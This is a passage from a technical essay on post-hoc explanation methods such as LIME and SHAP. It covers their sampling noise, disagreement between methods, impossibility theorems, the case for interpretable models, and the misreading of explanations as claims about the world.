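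At the default bandwidth, ν is 0.25 and the first exponential is e¹⁶⁰. For a text with 30 distinct words, the formula gives more than 10⁸² perturbations, far too many to run. By the theorem, this many are enough, but LIME may not need them all. In the experiments, 5,000 perturbations gave weights close to their limits, and Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that their bound is much too pessimistic for long texts. The bound correctly shows, however, that a narrow bandwidth makes sampling harder.

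Their formulas also lead to a more practical estimate. With a wide bandwidth and a few dozen words, the standard error of a weight is roughly

2.4 × s / √n

where *s* is the typical size of the surrogate's errors, assumed to be similar for all perturbations. If *s* is 0.3 and *n* is 5,000, the standard error is about 0.01. That is small compared with a weight of 0.7, but two words whose weights differ by less than about 0.03 could easily swap places in the next run. The default can therefore be enough to identify the most important word and too few to decide which words come ninth and tenth. With only 50 perturbations, the standard error would be about 0.1, and Mardaoui and Garreau found that explanations varied wildly.

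A narrow bandwidth makes this worse because most perturbations get very little weight. At a bandwidth of 5, only about 11 per cent keep more than half of their full weight, and each of those is missing only a few words. The fit therefore has much less information about what happens when any particular word is absent.

### Perturbations unlike real inputs

Widening the bandwidth reduces the noise, but it gives more influence to off-distribution texts, which are short and ungrammatical because LIME has removed so many of their words.

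When TF-IDF scores are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, deleting words also changes the scores of the words that remain. If a review has 30 words with equal scores, each score is 1/√30, or about 0.18. If LIME deletes all but one of them, the score of the last word rises to 1. The model may never have received such a high score for that word in training, and its output may be far from anything it would produce for a real review. LIME still uses that output to fit the surrogate, though with a low weight.

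In tabular data, the problem arises because LIME samples each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even features that are highly correlated in the data become uncorrelated in LIME's perturbations. For example, LIME might create a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. Nothing in training makes the model's output for such an applicant meaningful, so LIME's weights partly reflect arbitrary outputs.

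Choosing the right bandwidth is not enough to avoid this. A narrow bandwidth keeps the perturbations realistic, but it gives noisier estimates and can hide combinations of words. A wide one tests the model on inputs where its behaviour may not matter.

### Recent repairs

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes two parts of LIME for tabular data. Its method, HF-LIME, draws points from a ball around the original input instead of giving distant points less weight, so it doesn't waste queries on points that barely affect the fit. It also replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a piecewise-linear one, whose slope for each feature can change at certain values.

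Across five datasets and three types of model, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. The error measures how far the surrogate's predictions were from the model's on 50,000 new points drawn near each input. An earlier method, LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling with a linear surrogate, had already reduced the error by 47 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from where the points are sampled. HF-LIME isn't always better than LEMON. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default bandwidth, the errors were 0.985 for LIME, 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for HF-LIME.

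The lower error applies to the whole piecewise surrogate. HF-LIME gives each feature a single number by adding up the coefficients of the pieces that involve it, so the total doesn't show where each slope applies. A user who reads only these totals may not benefit from the better fit. Shrestha and colleagues also call HF-LIME more stable, but they measured how much its error varied between inputs, not whether repeated runs gave the same explanation.

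*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fits an ordinary decision tree as the surrogate, then turns each yes/no split into a gradual transition and adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely. The paper reports that this method fits consistently better than LIME's usual surrogates but takes more computation.

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, departs further from LIME by measuring how much worse predictions become when a model is trained without a certain feature. It groups cases for which the same features matter and explains each case with the features' average importance in its group. This avoids mixing regions where the model behaves differently, but it requires a dataset and training new models, so querying the original model isn't enough.

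*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) finds the boundary where the predicted label changes. It starts with 150 points very close to the input, changes each one just enough to flip the model's label, then changes the result just enough to flip it back. It then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary. If the input is far from the boundary, the explanation describes what separates the labels at the boundary, which may differ from what affects the probability near the input.

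Three of ABLE's four versions use gradients, which an outsider doesn't have. The fourth finds the boundary using only queries. Khadka and colleagues compared these versions with LIME and several of its variants on six datasets and three types of neural network. GLIME, one of the variants, draws perturbations directly from the distribution that LIME creates by weighting. CALIME is designed to preserve causal relationships between the features, which it infers from a dataset.

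| Method | Fit (R²) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| ABLE, queries only | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| ABLE, best fit with gradients | 0.906 | 0.915 |

Stability here means the overlap between the top five features before and after a small random change to the input. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. The R² values are less comparable than they look, because Khadka and colleagues tested each of the older methods on points from its own neighbourhood, and a method that samples widely has to approximate the model over a larger area.

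### Does a more stable explanation describe the model better?

Greater stability does not necessarily make an explanation more faithful. GLIME was more stable than LIME in these tests but fitted the models equally well. CALIME fitted the models better than LIME but was much less stable. ABLE improved both stability and fit, which shows that the two are compatible.

An explanation can be stable and still fit the model poorly. For one network trained on credit data, LIME's stability was 1.000, the maximum, while its R² was only 0.385. LIME picked the same five features every time, but its surrogate missed most of the variation in the model's output. The narrow fit in the food example is also stable. It gives three zeros on every run, and so doesn't show that the model responds to any of the words.

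Instability is still a useful warning. If the top feature changes when LIME runs again with the same settings, at least one of the explanations is a poor estimate of the weights LIME would converge to with more samples. Agreement between runs shows only that sampling noise is low. Those limiting weights may still describe the wrong neighbourhood or average over cases that don't apply.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave too much weight to agreement between LIME's explanations. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants whom COMPAS had rated high-risk. Race and age were consistently among the top five features, and the researchers considered the explanations trustworthy because the selected features varied little between runs and were the same for both defendants. Yet in their artificial data, LIME had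 often favoured features that mattered across the whole dataset over those that mattered for the individual case. They could have tested whether the imitation model's output for these two defendants depended on race by changing only the race in each record and querying the model again.

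## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Deleting one word at a time gave every word in the food example an importance of zero, while fitting a linear surrogate to all eight subsets gave weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Both calculations are correct. SHAP, the best-known alternative to LIME, gives a third set of numbers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) reported more than six million downloads of SHAP in a month, compared with more than 350,000 of LIME.

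### Dividing a prediction into shares

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 proposal for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features. We start with no features, add them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

The three words of the food example can arrive in six orders. "Food" raises the output from 0 to 1 unless both other words are already there, which happens in two orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. "About" raises the output only if it arrives after "everything" and before "food". That happens in one order, so its value is 1/6, and the same goes for "everything". In general,

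φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The features' shares of credit must add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output with no features. A feature missing from the input must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its share must not fall. The proof takes the model's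 output for each subset of features as given, so it doesn't show how to choose that output when a feature is absent.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features, about a billion subsets for a 30-word text. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a linear surrogate to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does. But Kernel SHAP's surrogate must match the model exactly on the full input and on the empty one. Kernel SHAP also gives most weight to subsets with nearly all or nearly none of the features, whereas LIME gives more weight to those close to the full input.

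With only three words, Kernel SHAP weights the six subsets between the empty and the full text equally. It then differs from the equal-weight surrogate only in that its formula must give 1 for the full text instead of 1.25. This constraint changes the words' weights to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The shares now add up exactly, but the formula imitates the model less well elsewhere, and the total squared error over the eight texts rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

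### Three answers for three words

All three calculations average the same effects with different weights. The table shows this for "food".

| Other words present | Change when "food" is added | Weight in single deletion | Weight in equal-weight surrogate | Weight in Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| about | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| everything | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
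| about, everything | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Single deletion uses only the last row, where "food" makes no difference. "About" has a non-zero effect only when "everything" is present and "food" is not. Single deletion gives that case a weight of 0, while the other two methods give it 1/4 and 1/6.

| Method | food | about | everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
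| Equal-weight surrogate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

Single deletion measures the effect of removing one word, while the surrogate gives a word's average effect over all combinations of the other words. Shapley values divide the prediction among the words, so they suit a user who needs shares that add up to the output.

### What stands in for an absent feature?

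A word can simply disappear from a text, but a lending model needs some value for income. SHAP therefore replaces absent features with values from a dataset and averages the model's outputs. There are two common ways to choose these values:

independent replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

matched replacement: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The first keeps the known features x_S and draws the rest from the data without regard to x_S, while the second draws the rest only from cases that fit x_S.

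Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, and does not use home ownership. In the data, half the applicants have high incomes, half own homes, and 90 per cent of the homeowners have high incomes. We want to explain the output of 1 for a homeowner with a high income.

| Features known | Output, independent replacement | Output, matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
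| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| home ownership | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, the Shapley value of income is 0.5 and that of home ownership is 0. With matched replacement, learning that the applicant owns a home raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 if income is unknown, and changes nothing if income is known. Home ownership therefore gets (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 and income gets (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, so home ownership receives two fifths of the credit even though the model never uses it.

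*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over giving features credit for indirect influence, which some researchers welcome and others find paradoxical. It also finds serious problems with both kinds of replacement. Matched replacement requires another model of how the features are related, while independent replacement produces off-distribution inputs.

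In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for independent replacement because dropping a feature is an intervention, not an observation. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with matched replacement but suggest assuming that the features are independent to simplify the calculation. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation the right quantity and attempts to "improve" it misguided.

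The choice should depend on the purpose. To find out whether a model uses a field on the application form, we need independent replacement, because it never credits a field that the model ignores. Matched replacement is better for finding out what the field reveals about the likely prediction. If race and postcode were correlated, it would credit race even in a model that uses only postcodes. That might interest someone looking for indirect discrimination, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know the model's inputs.

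*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third definition, which sets the known features by intervention and lets the other features change in response. In the lending example, home ownership gets no credit if a high income leads people to buy homes but owning a home doesn't affect income. It would get some credit if owning a home raised income.

A value of zero is no easier to interpret. *Null importance* (2026) notes that its meaning depends entirely on the choice of v. For example, if v measures how accurately the features in S predict the outcome, a feature that adds nothing once all the others are known can still get credit because it helps when some of them are missing. Even with independent replacement, zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. In a linear model, the Shapley value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average,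 so an applicant with exactly the average income gets zero for income however much the model depends on it.

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

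Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explanation ranks income first, age second and debt third, with positive weights for income and age and a negative one for debt. Another ranks income first, debt second and age third, with a positive weight only for income. Over these three features, the scores are:

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features on both lists | 3/3 |
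| Rank agreement | share on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, loan applications, news sentences and photographs. They used enough samples that adding more would not have changed the explanations significantly, so random sampling can't account for most of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

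Methods can appear to agree by chance when there are few features. The criminal records have only seven features, and the comparison used the top five, so two random lists would share 71 per cent of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 on these records would therefore be no better than chance. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

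In a separate survey, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. For gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, the figure was 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

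The paper's most quoted figure is that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement, and five had no answer. The group is too small to estimate how common these responses are, but it's striking that only two people suggested measuring faithfulness, which means checking the explanations against the model.

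### Finding the source of a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because each is more likely to produce a different false explanation. Correct explanations can also disagree, even about a model simple enough to read directly. Suppose a model outputs 3*a* + *b*, and the input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, which ranks *a* first. Gradient × input gives 3 and 10, which ranks *b* first. If *a* averages 0 in the data and *b* averages 10, SHAP with independent replacement gives 3 and 0, so *b* gets no credit for the prediction.

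This example also helps explain a pattern in the 2022 results. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between the two groups was consistently poor. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while the second measures how much the feature's current value contributes compared with a reference value, usually zero.

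Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see. A method must define what it means for a feature to be absent, and may also need a reference input, a path from that reference to the real input, or a distribution of perturbations. Methods that work backwards through a neural network need a rule for what quantity to pass from layer to layer.

Changing only the reference input can change a method's conclusion. Suppose a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to the second feature when the reference is (1, 0), because the first feature is then the same in both inputs. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, therefore also counts differences between settings of the same method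 as disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability or its logarithm, and use the same features. They then suggest comparing the references the methods use and how they treat absent features, and measuring the sampling error by running each method with more samples. A difference counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. However, they also state a stronger principle, that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model.

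The food example shows that this is too strong. If the model added a fixed amount for each word, the change from adding "food" would be the same in every row of the first table, and single deletion, the equal-weight surrogate and Shapley values would all agree. They disagree, so the words must interact. The disagreement can't show which words interact, but it is a reason not to read any of the lists as a simple sum.

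*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to differences in how methods handle interactions and correlated features. It splits the possible inputs into regions where interactions and correlations matter as little as possible. In the food example, a decision tree that splits first on "food" and then on "about" gives three regions. At most one word still affects the output in each region, so the methods agree, but the user has to read three explanations instead of one.

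### When equally good models disagree

Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different kinds of model on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8 per cent differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8 per cent had none in common. For instance, sex might be in the top three for a logistic regression but not for a collection of decision trees, so an audit would raise a concern only about the regression. Both explanations could be right, because the models may reach the same prediction in different ways.

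Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can reconcile such models. Their theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset and uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature *j* above feature *k* whenever the model's importance score for *j* is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration.
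- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because it takes the importance scores as given. The theorem also assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

To prove this, suppose one lending model gives income a higher score than the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and another gives the debt ratio a higher score. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must then put income above the debt ratio for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put the debt ratio above income, which is a contradiction. If we put the debt ratio above income instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

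A single ranking of features can't match two models that rank them differently, and such models should usually exist. If two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data, we can swap them inside a model and get another that is just as accurate, with their importance scores swapped. Unless the training procedure is biased towards one of these models, we get one or the other by chance. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets when they retrained models with different random seeds. They argue that explanations of single predictions are on average at least as unstable, if the variation between models is roughly independent of the variation between cases.

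When the two features have different effects on the outcome, the ranking can become stable, but the paper's simulations disagree about how large the difference must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, rankings flipped 48 per cent of the time in one simulation and never in another. If the effects are equal, matched replacement doesn't help, because the two features are still interchangeable.

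When a lender refuses a loan and gives "low income" as the reason, that reason may be correct, since a ranking can be both faithful and complete for the particular model the lender used. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless describe the stated reason as a coin flip, because another training run might have put the debt ratio above income. The theorem rules out the broader claim that any good model trained on the same data would have refused the applicant for that reason.

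### Does averaging help?

Averaging over models is reasonable for a claim about what good models have in common. Caraker and colleagues train several models with different random seeds and average each feature's importance. In tests on artificial data, rankings of correlated features flipped 16 to 19 per cent of the time with one model and 3 to 4 per cent of the time with averages over 25 models. Repeating SHAP on resampled data without training new models left the flip rate unchanged.

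Some pairs of features need many more models to settle their order. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size still swapped places 30 per cent of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50. If two features are interchangeable, no number of models will settle their order, and the accurate result is a tie. An outsider can't use this method, since it requires the training data and the means to train new models.

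The average may also describe none of the models. If half of them use only income and the other half use only the debt ratio, the average gives the two features equal importance, although no model uses both. That would be a fair summary of what the data allow, but the wrong reason to give an applicant whom one of those models refused.

Averaging different methods on the same model is harder to justify. In the food example, the three results average about 0.47 for "food" and 0.14 for each of the other words. These averages don't predict the effect of deleting a word, and they don't add up to the output. Averaging cancels random errors when several calculations estimate the same quantity, but these three calculations have no random error and measure different quantities.

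Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. They train neural networks with an extra penalty when two gradient methods disagree. On housing data, the penalty raised the pairwise rank agreement between those methods from 87 to 96 per cent, and between LIME and SmoothGrad, which it didn't involve, from 56 to 79 per cent. On another dataset, it lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They suggest that the penalty may make the network more linear, which would reduce the interactions that make methods diverge. They also caution that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. The procedure can't resolve a disagreement about a model already in use, because it trains a different model.

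## What can be concluded about a model from its explanations?

Even if every method gave a loan applicant the same attribution, the applicant might not know whether a higher income would have raised the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that people cannot reliably answer such questions from some widely used attributions, even when those are computed without sampling error.

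### Opposite models with the same attribution

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some reference inputs. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP with independent replacement and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

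If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, because that feature must receive the whole difference. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, and we want to explain the score of someone who earns 50,000. In the table, *x* is income in thousands.

| Model's score | Score at 50 | Average score | Attribution | Effect of earning slightly more |
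|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | score rises |
| 1 − x/100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | score falls |
| x/100 up to 60, then 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | score rises |
| 0 below 40, then 1 − x/100 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | score falls |

Attributions of zero and 0.32 can each come from a model that rewards extra income or from one that penalizes it. The first and third models are identical for incomes up to 60,000, and their attributions differ only because the models treat higher earners differently. That difference doesn't affect whether a small raise would help this applicant.

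Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for most neural networks, then for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both. The proof keeps the chosen behaviour near the input and adjusts the model further away until the average used to compute the attribution has the required value.

A user may want a rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often such a rule is right on the rising model it handles worst and on the falling model it handles worst. These two rates can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves with 0.5 for each. In the table, any rule that is right about the first model is wrong about the second.

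This problem arises on average as well as in the worst case, even for simple curves such as *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference inputs are −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution at *x* = 1 is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. The two have opposite signs whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31 per cent of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test.

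Researchers do draw such conclusions. Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria for cancer trials, and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The Shapley values alone could not establish this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was wrong.

LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction, as the food example showed, so LIME is not complete and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also assumes features that can take more than a few values, which rules out features that only record whether a word is present. In the experiments, LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The version tested sampled numbers close to the input and did not group them into bins, so the results may not apply to the standard software.

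Querying the model directly can answer a question that the attribution could not. In the lending example, the first and third models give an income of 55,000 a score of 0.55, and the other two give it 0.45. More complicated questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a model reacts to a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 queries would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, with no false alarms, provided the user knows a limit on how quickly the output can change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together.

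### When does an explanation add to the prediction?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They begin with a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Seeing the prediction rules out every model that would have given this input a different output. Seeing the explanation as well may rule out more. The explanation is informative if

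P(the outputs still possible on S after the explanation are fewer than those possible after the prediction) > 0

where S is a random sample of other inputs. If an explanation is uninformative, then for practically any finite sample, every combination of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

Suppose the user knows that the score is a linear function of income. The score and gradient at 50,000 then determine the whole line, so the gradient is informative. But if the line may have tiny ripples, the gradient could be the slope of a ripple, and learning it does not narrow the range of possible scores at 51,000.

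Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four types of explanation, including anchors and counterfactual explanations. An anchor is a rule describing a region where the model gives all or most cases the same label as the input. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different label, such as the same application with less debt.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
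|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | functions whose slope is limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees up to a fixed depth |
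| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

Explanations can be uninformative for deep trees because these trees can isolate each case in a sample within a tiny region and give it any output. The regions can be so small that the Shapley values, or the share of exceptions to an anchor, stay the same. SHAP is uninformative even for a sum of one-feature trees, although it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. If a tree may split between incomes of 50,000 and 51,000, we can't infer anything certain about the contribution of 51,000 from that of 50,000.

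The nearest counterfactual is informative because no closer input can have the other label. But programs that look for counterfactuals usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them. For anchors, this assumes that their regions don't overlap.

The positive results are weaker than the word "informative" suggests. They hold for trees of any fixed depth, but a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves. For a tree that large, the proof shows that the explanation rules something out only when the sample has about a million cases.

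The negative results, however, concern only what the user can rule out with certainty. If an attribution points to a watermark, the user has good reason to suspect the model, even though some harmless model could have produced the same attribution. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work, and they say their results don't make explanations useless for exploring data or finding bugs. They are more worried about safety and legal decisions, where people expect conclusions they can rely on. A provider could help by supplying the explanation with a guaranteed limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

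These theorems cover only tabular data, and none deals with LIME as people use it. Günther and colleagues call LIME a variant of gradients, and many of their negative results extend to anything that can be calculated from the gradient at the input. LIME's weights usually can't be calculated that way, because they average the model's outputs over perturbations that may be far from the input. The argument about deep trees would probably still apply to LIME, since changing the output in a few tiny regions would barely affect those averages, but the paper doesn't prove this.

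### Rudin's case for readable models

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every input only if it is already simple. This would support Rudin's proposal to use a readable model from the start when the stakes are high.

Rudin argues that doing so need not reduce accuracy. When the data are tables of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Somebody has to enter all this information, and if each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain a mistake.

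People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They wouldn't learn it from a list of the most important features, because the list can only include features that the model receives.

Even an accurate explanation may contain too little detail. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, which mark the areas that a neural network used as evidence for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they can't show why the network would choose one label over the other. Someone who saw only the "husky" map might find it convincing.

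Companies have little incentive to look for simple models, because they can't easily charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker policy would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

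Neither rule would help if no readable model performed well enough. Rudin had not found a high-stakes application where every readable model fell short, but had worked mostly with structured data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model trained to route its predictions through labelled concepts. The model adds up the concepts' contributions to each output token. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

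This weakens the assumption that a capable language model has to be opaque. But nobody can check Steerling-8B by hand as they could check three rules, because it uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts, an ordinary network determines which ones apply, and part of the prediction bypasses them.

### What explanations are still good for

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) answer Rudin and other critics partly by making the same comparison to people as Lipton, and add that we rely on experts' explanations anyway. They argue that an explanation can misdescribe a model's calculation and still provide "functional understanding", which includes the ability to predict how changing the input will change the output.

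Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem calls this ability into question for SHAP. A doctor may gain it from an explanation if the model happens to be simple near this patient, but the explanation doesn't show whether this is the case. The defence is therefore most convincing when somebody checks the predictions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes this position, treating local explanations as limited tools that need empirical validation.

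An explanation can be less accurate if it is only used to suggest what to test. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. If LIME highlighted the patch containing the word, the hospital could cover that patch and run the network again. A change in the output would show that the network reacts to the patch, whether or not LIME's other weights were right. If the output stayed the same, the word might still matter in combination with something else, as in the food example.

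### From the model to the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. For example, Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda presented SHAP values as evidence of what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

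Suppose a model of this kind gives breakfast ratings a large positive attribution. Before spending more on breakfast, a manager would need to know that the model's output rises with those ratings, and that guests' satisfaction does too. Even then, better breakfasts might not make guests happier, because well-run hotels may have both good breakfasts and the comfortable rooms that please guests. The pneumonia model had the same problem, since asthma itself did not protect patients.

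Ragodos and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations support conclusions about the data. They simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect. The explanations often got even the signs of the effects wrong, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent, the data included all the relevant ones, and the model predicted well.

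A SHAP value can have the opposite sign from a feature's effect because it depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. Suppose each extra thousand of income raises the outcome by 0.01, and the average income is 50,000. Someone who earns 40,000 gets a Shapley value of 0.01 × (40 − 50) = −0.1, although the effect of income is positive. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the Shapley value by the difference from the average, which gives −0.1/−10 = 0.01. This recovers the effect exactly because each extra thousand has the same effect at every income. If the relationship is curved, the effect varies with income, so there is no single effect to recover.

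Changing LIME's settings and averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but combining LIME with SHAP did not. None of these remedies removed the problem, and Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations only to propose hypotheses about the data. Testing those hypotheses requires a separate study, because further queries can only show whether the explanation is right about the model, which may itself be wrong about hotels.

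### Explanations from an interested party

A company that has to justify a decision may prefer a convenient explanation to an accurate one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that the provider has many undetectable ways to influence an explanation. With LIME, for example, a provider could pick a bandwidth that gives a word such as "came" the sign it prefers. A provider could also build a model whose explanations hide the real basis for its decisions.

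Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the harm with a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, a borrower who pays off a debt because a lender blamed it for a refusal could be refused again.

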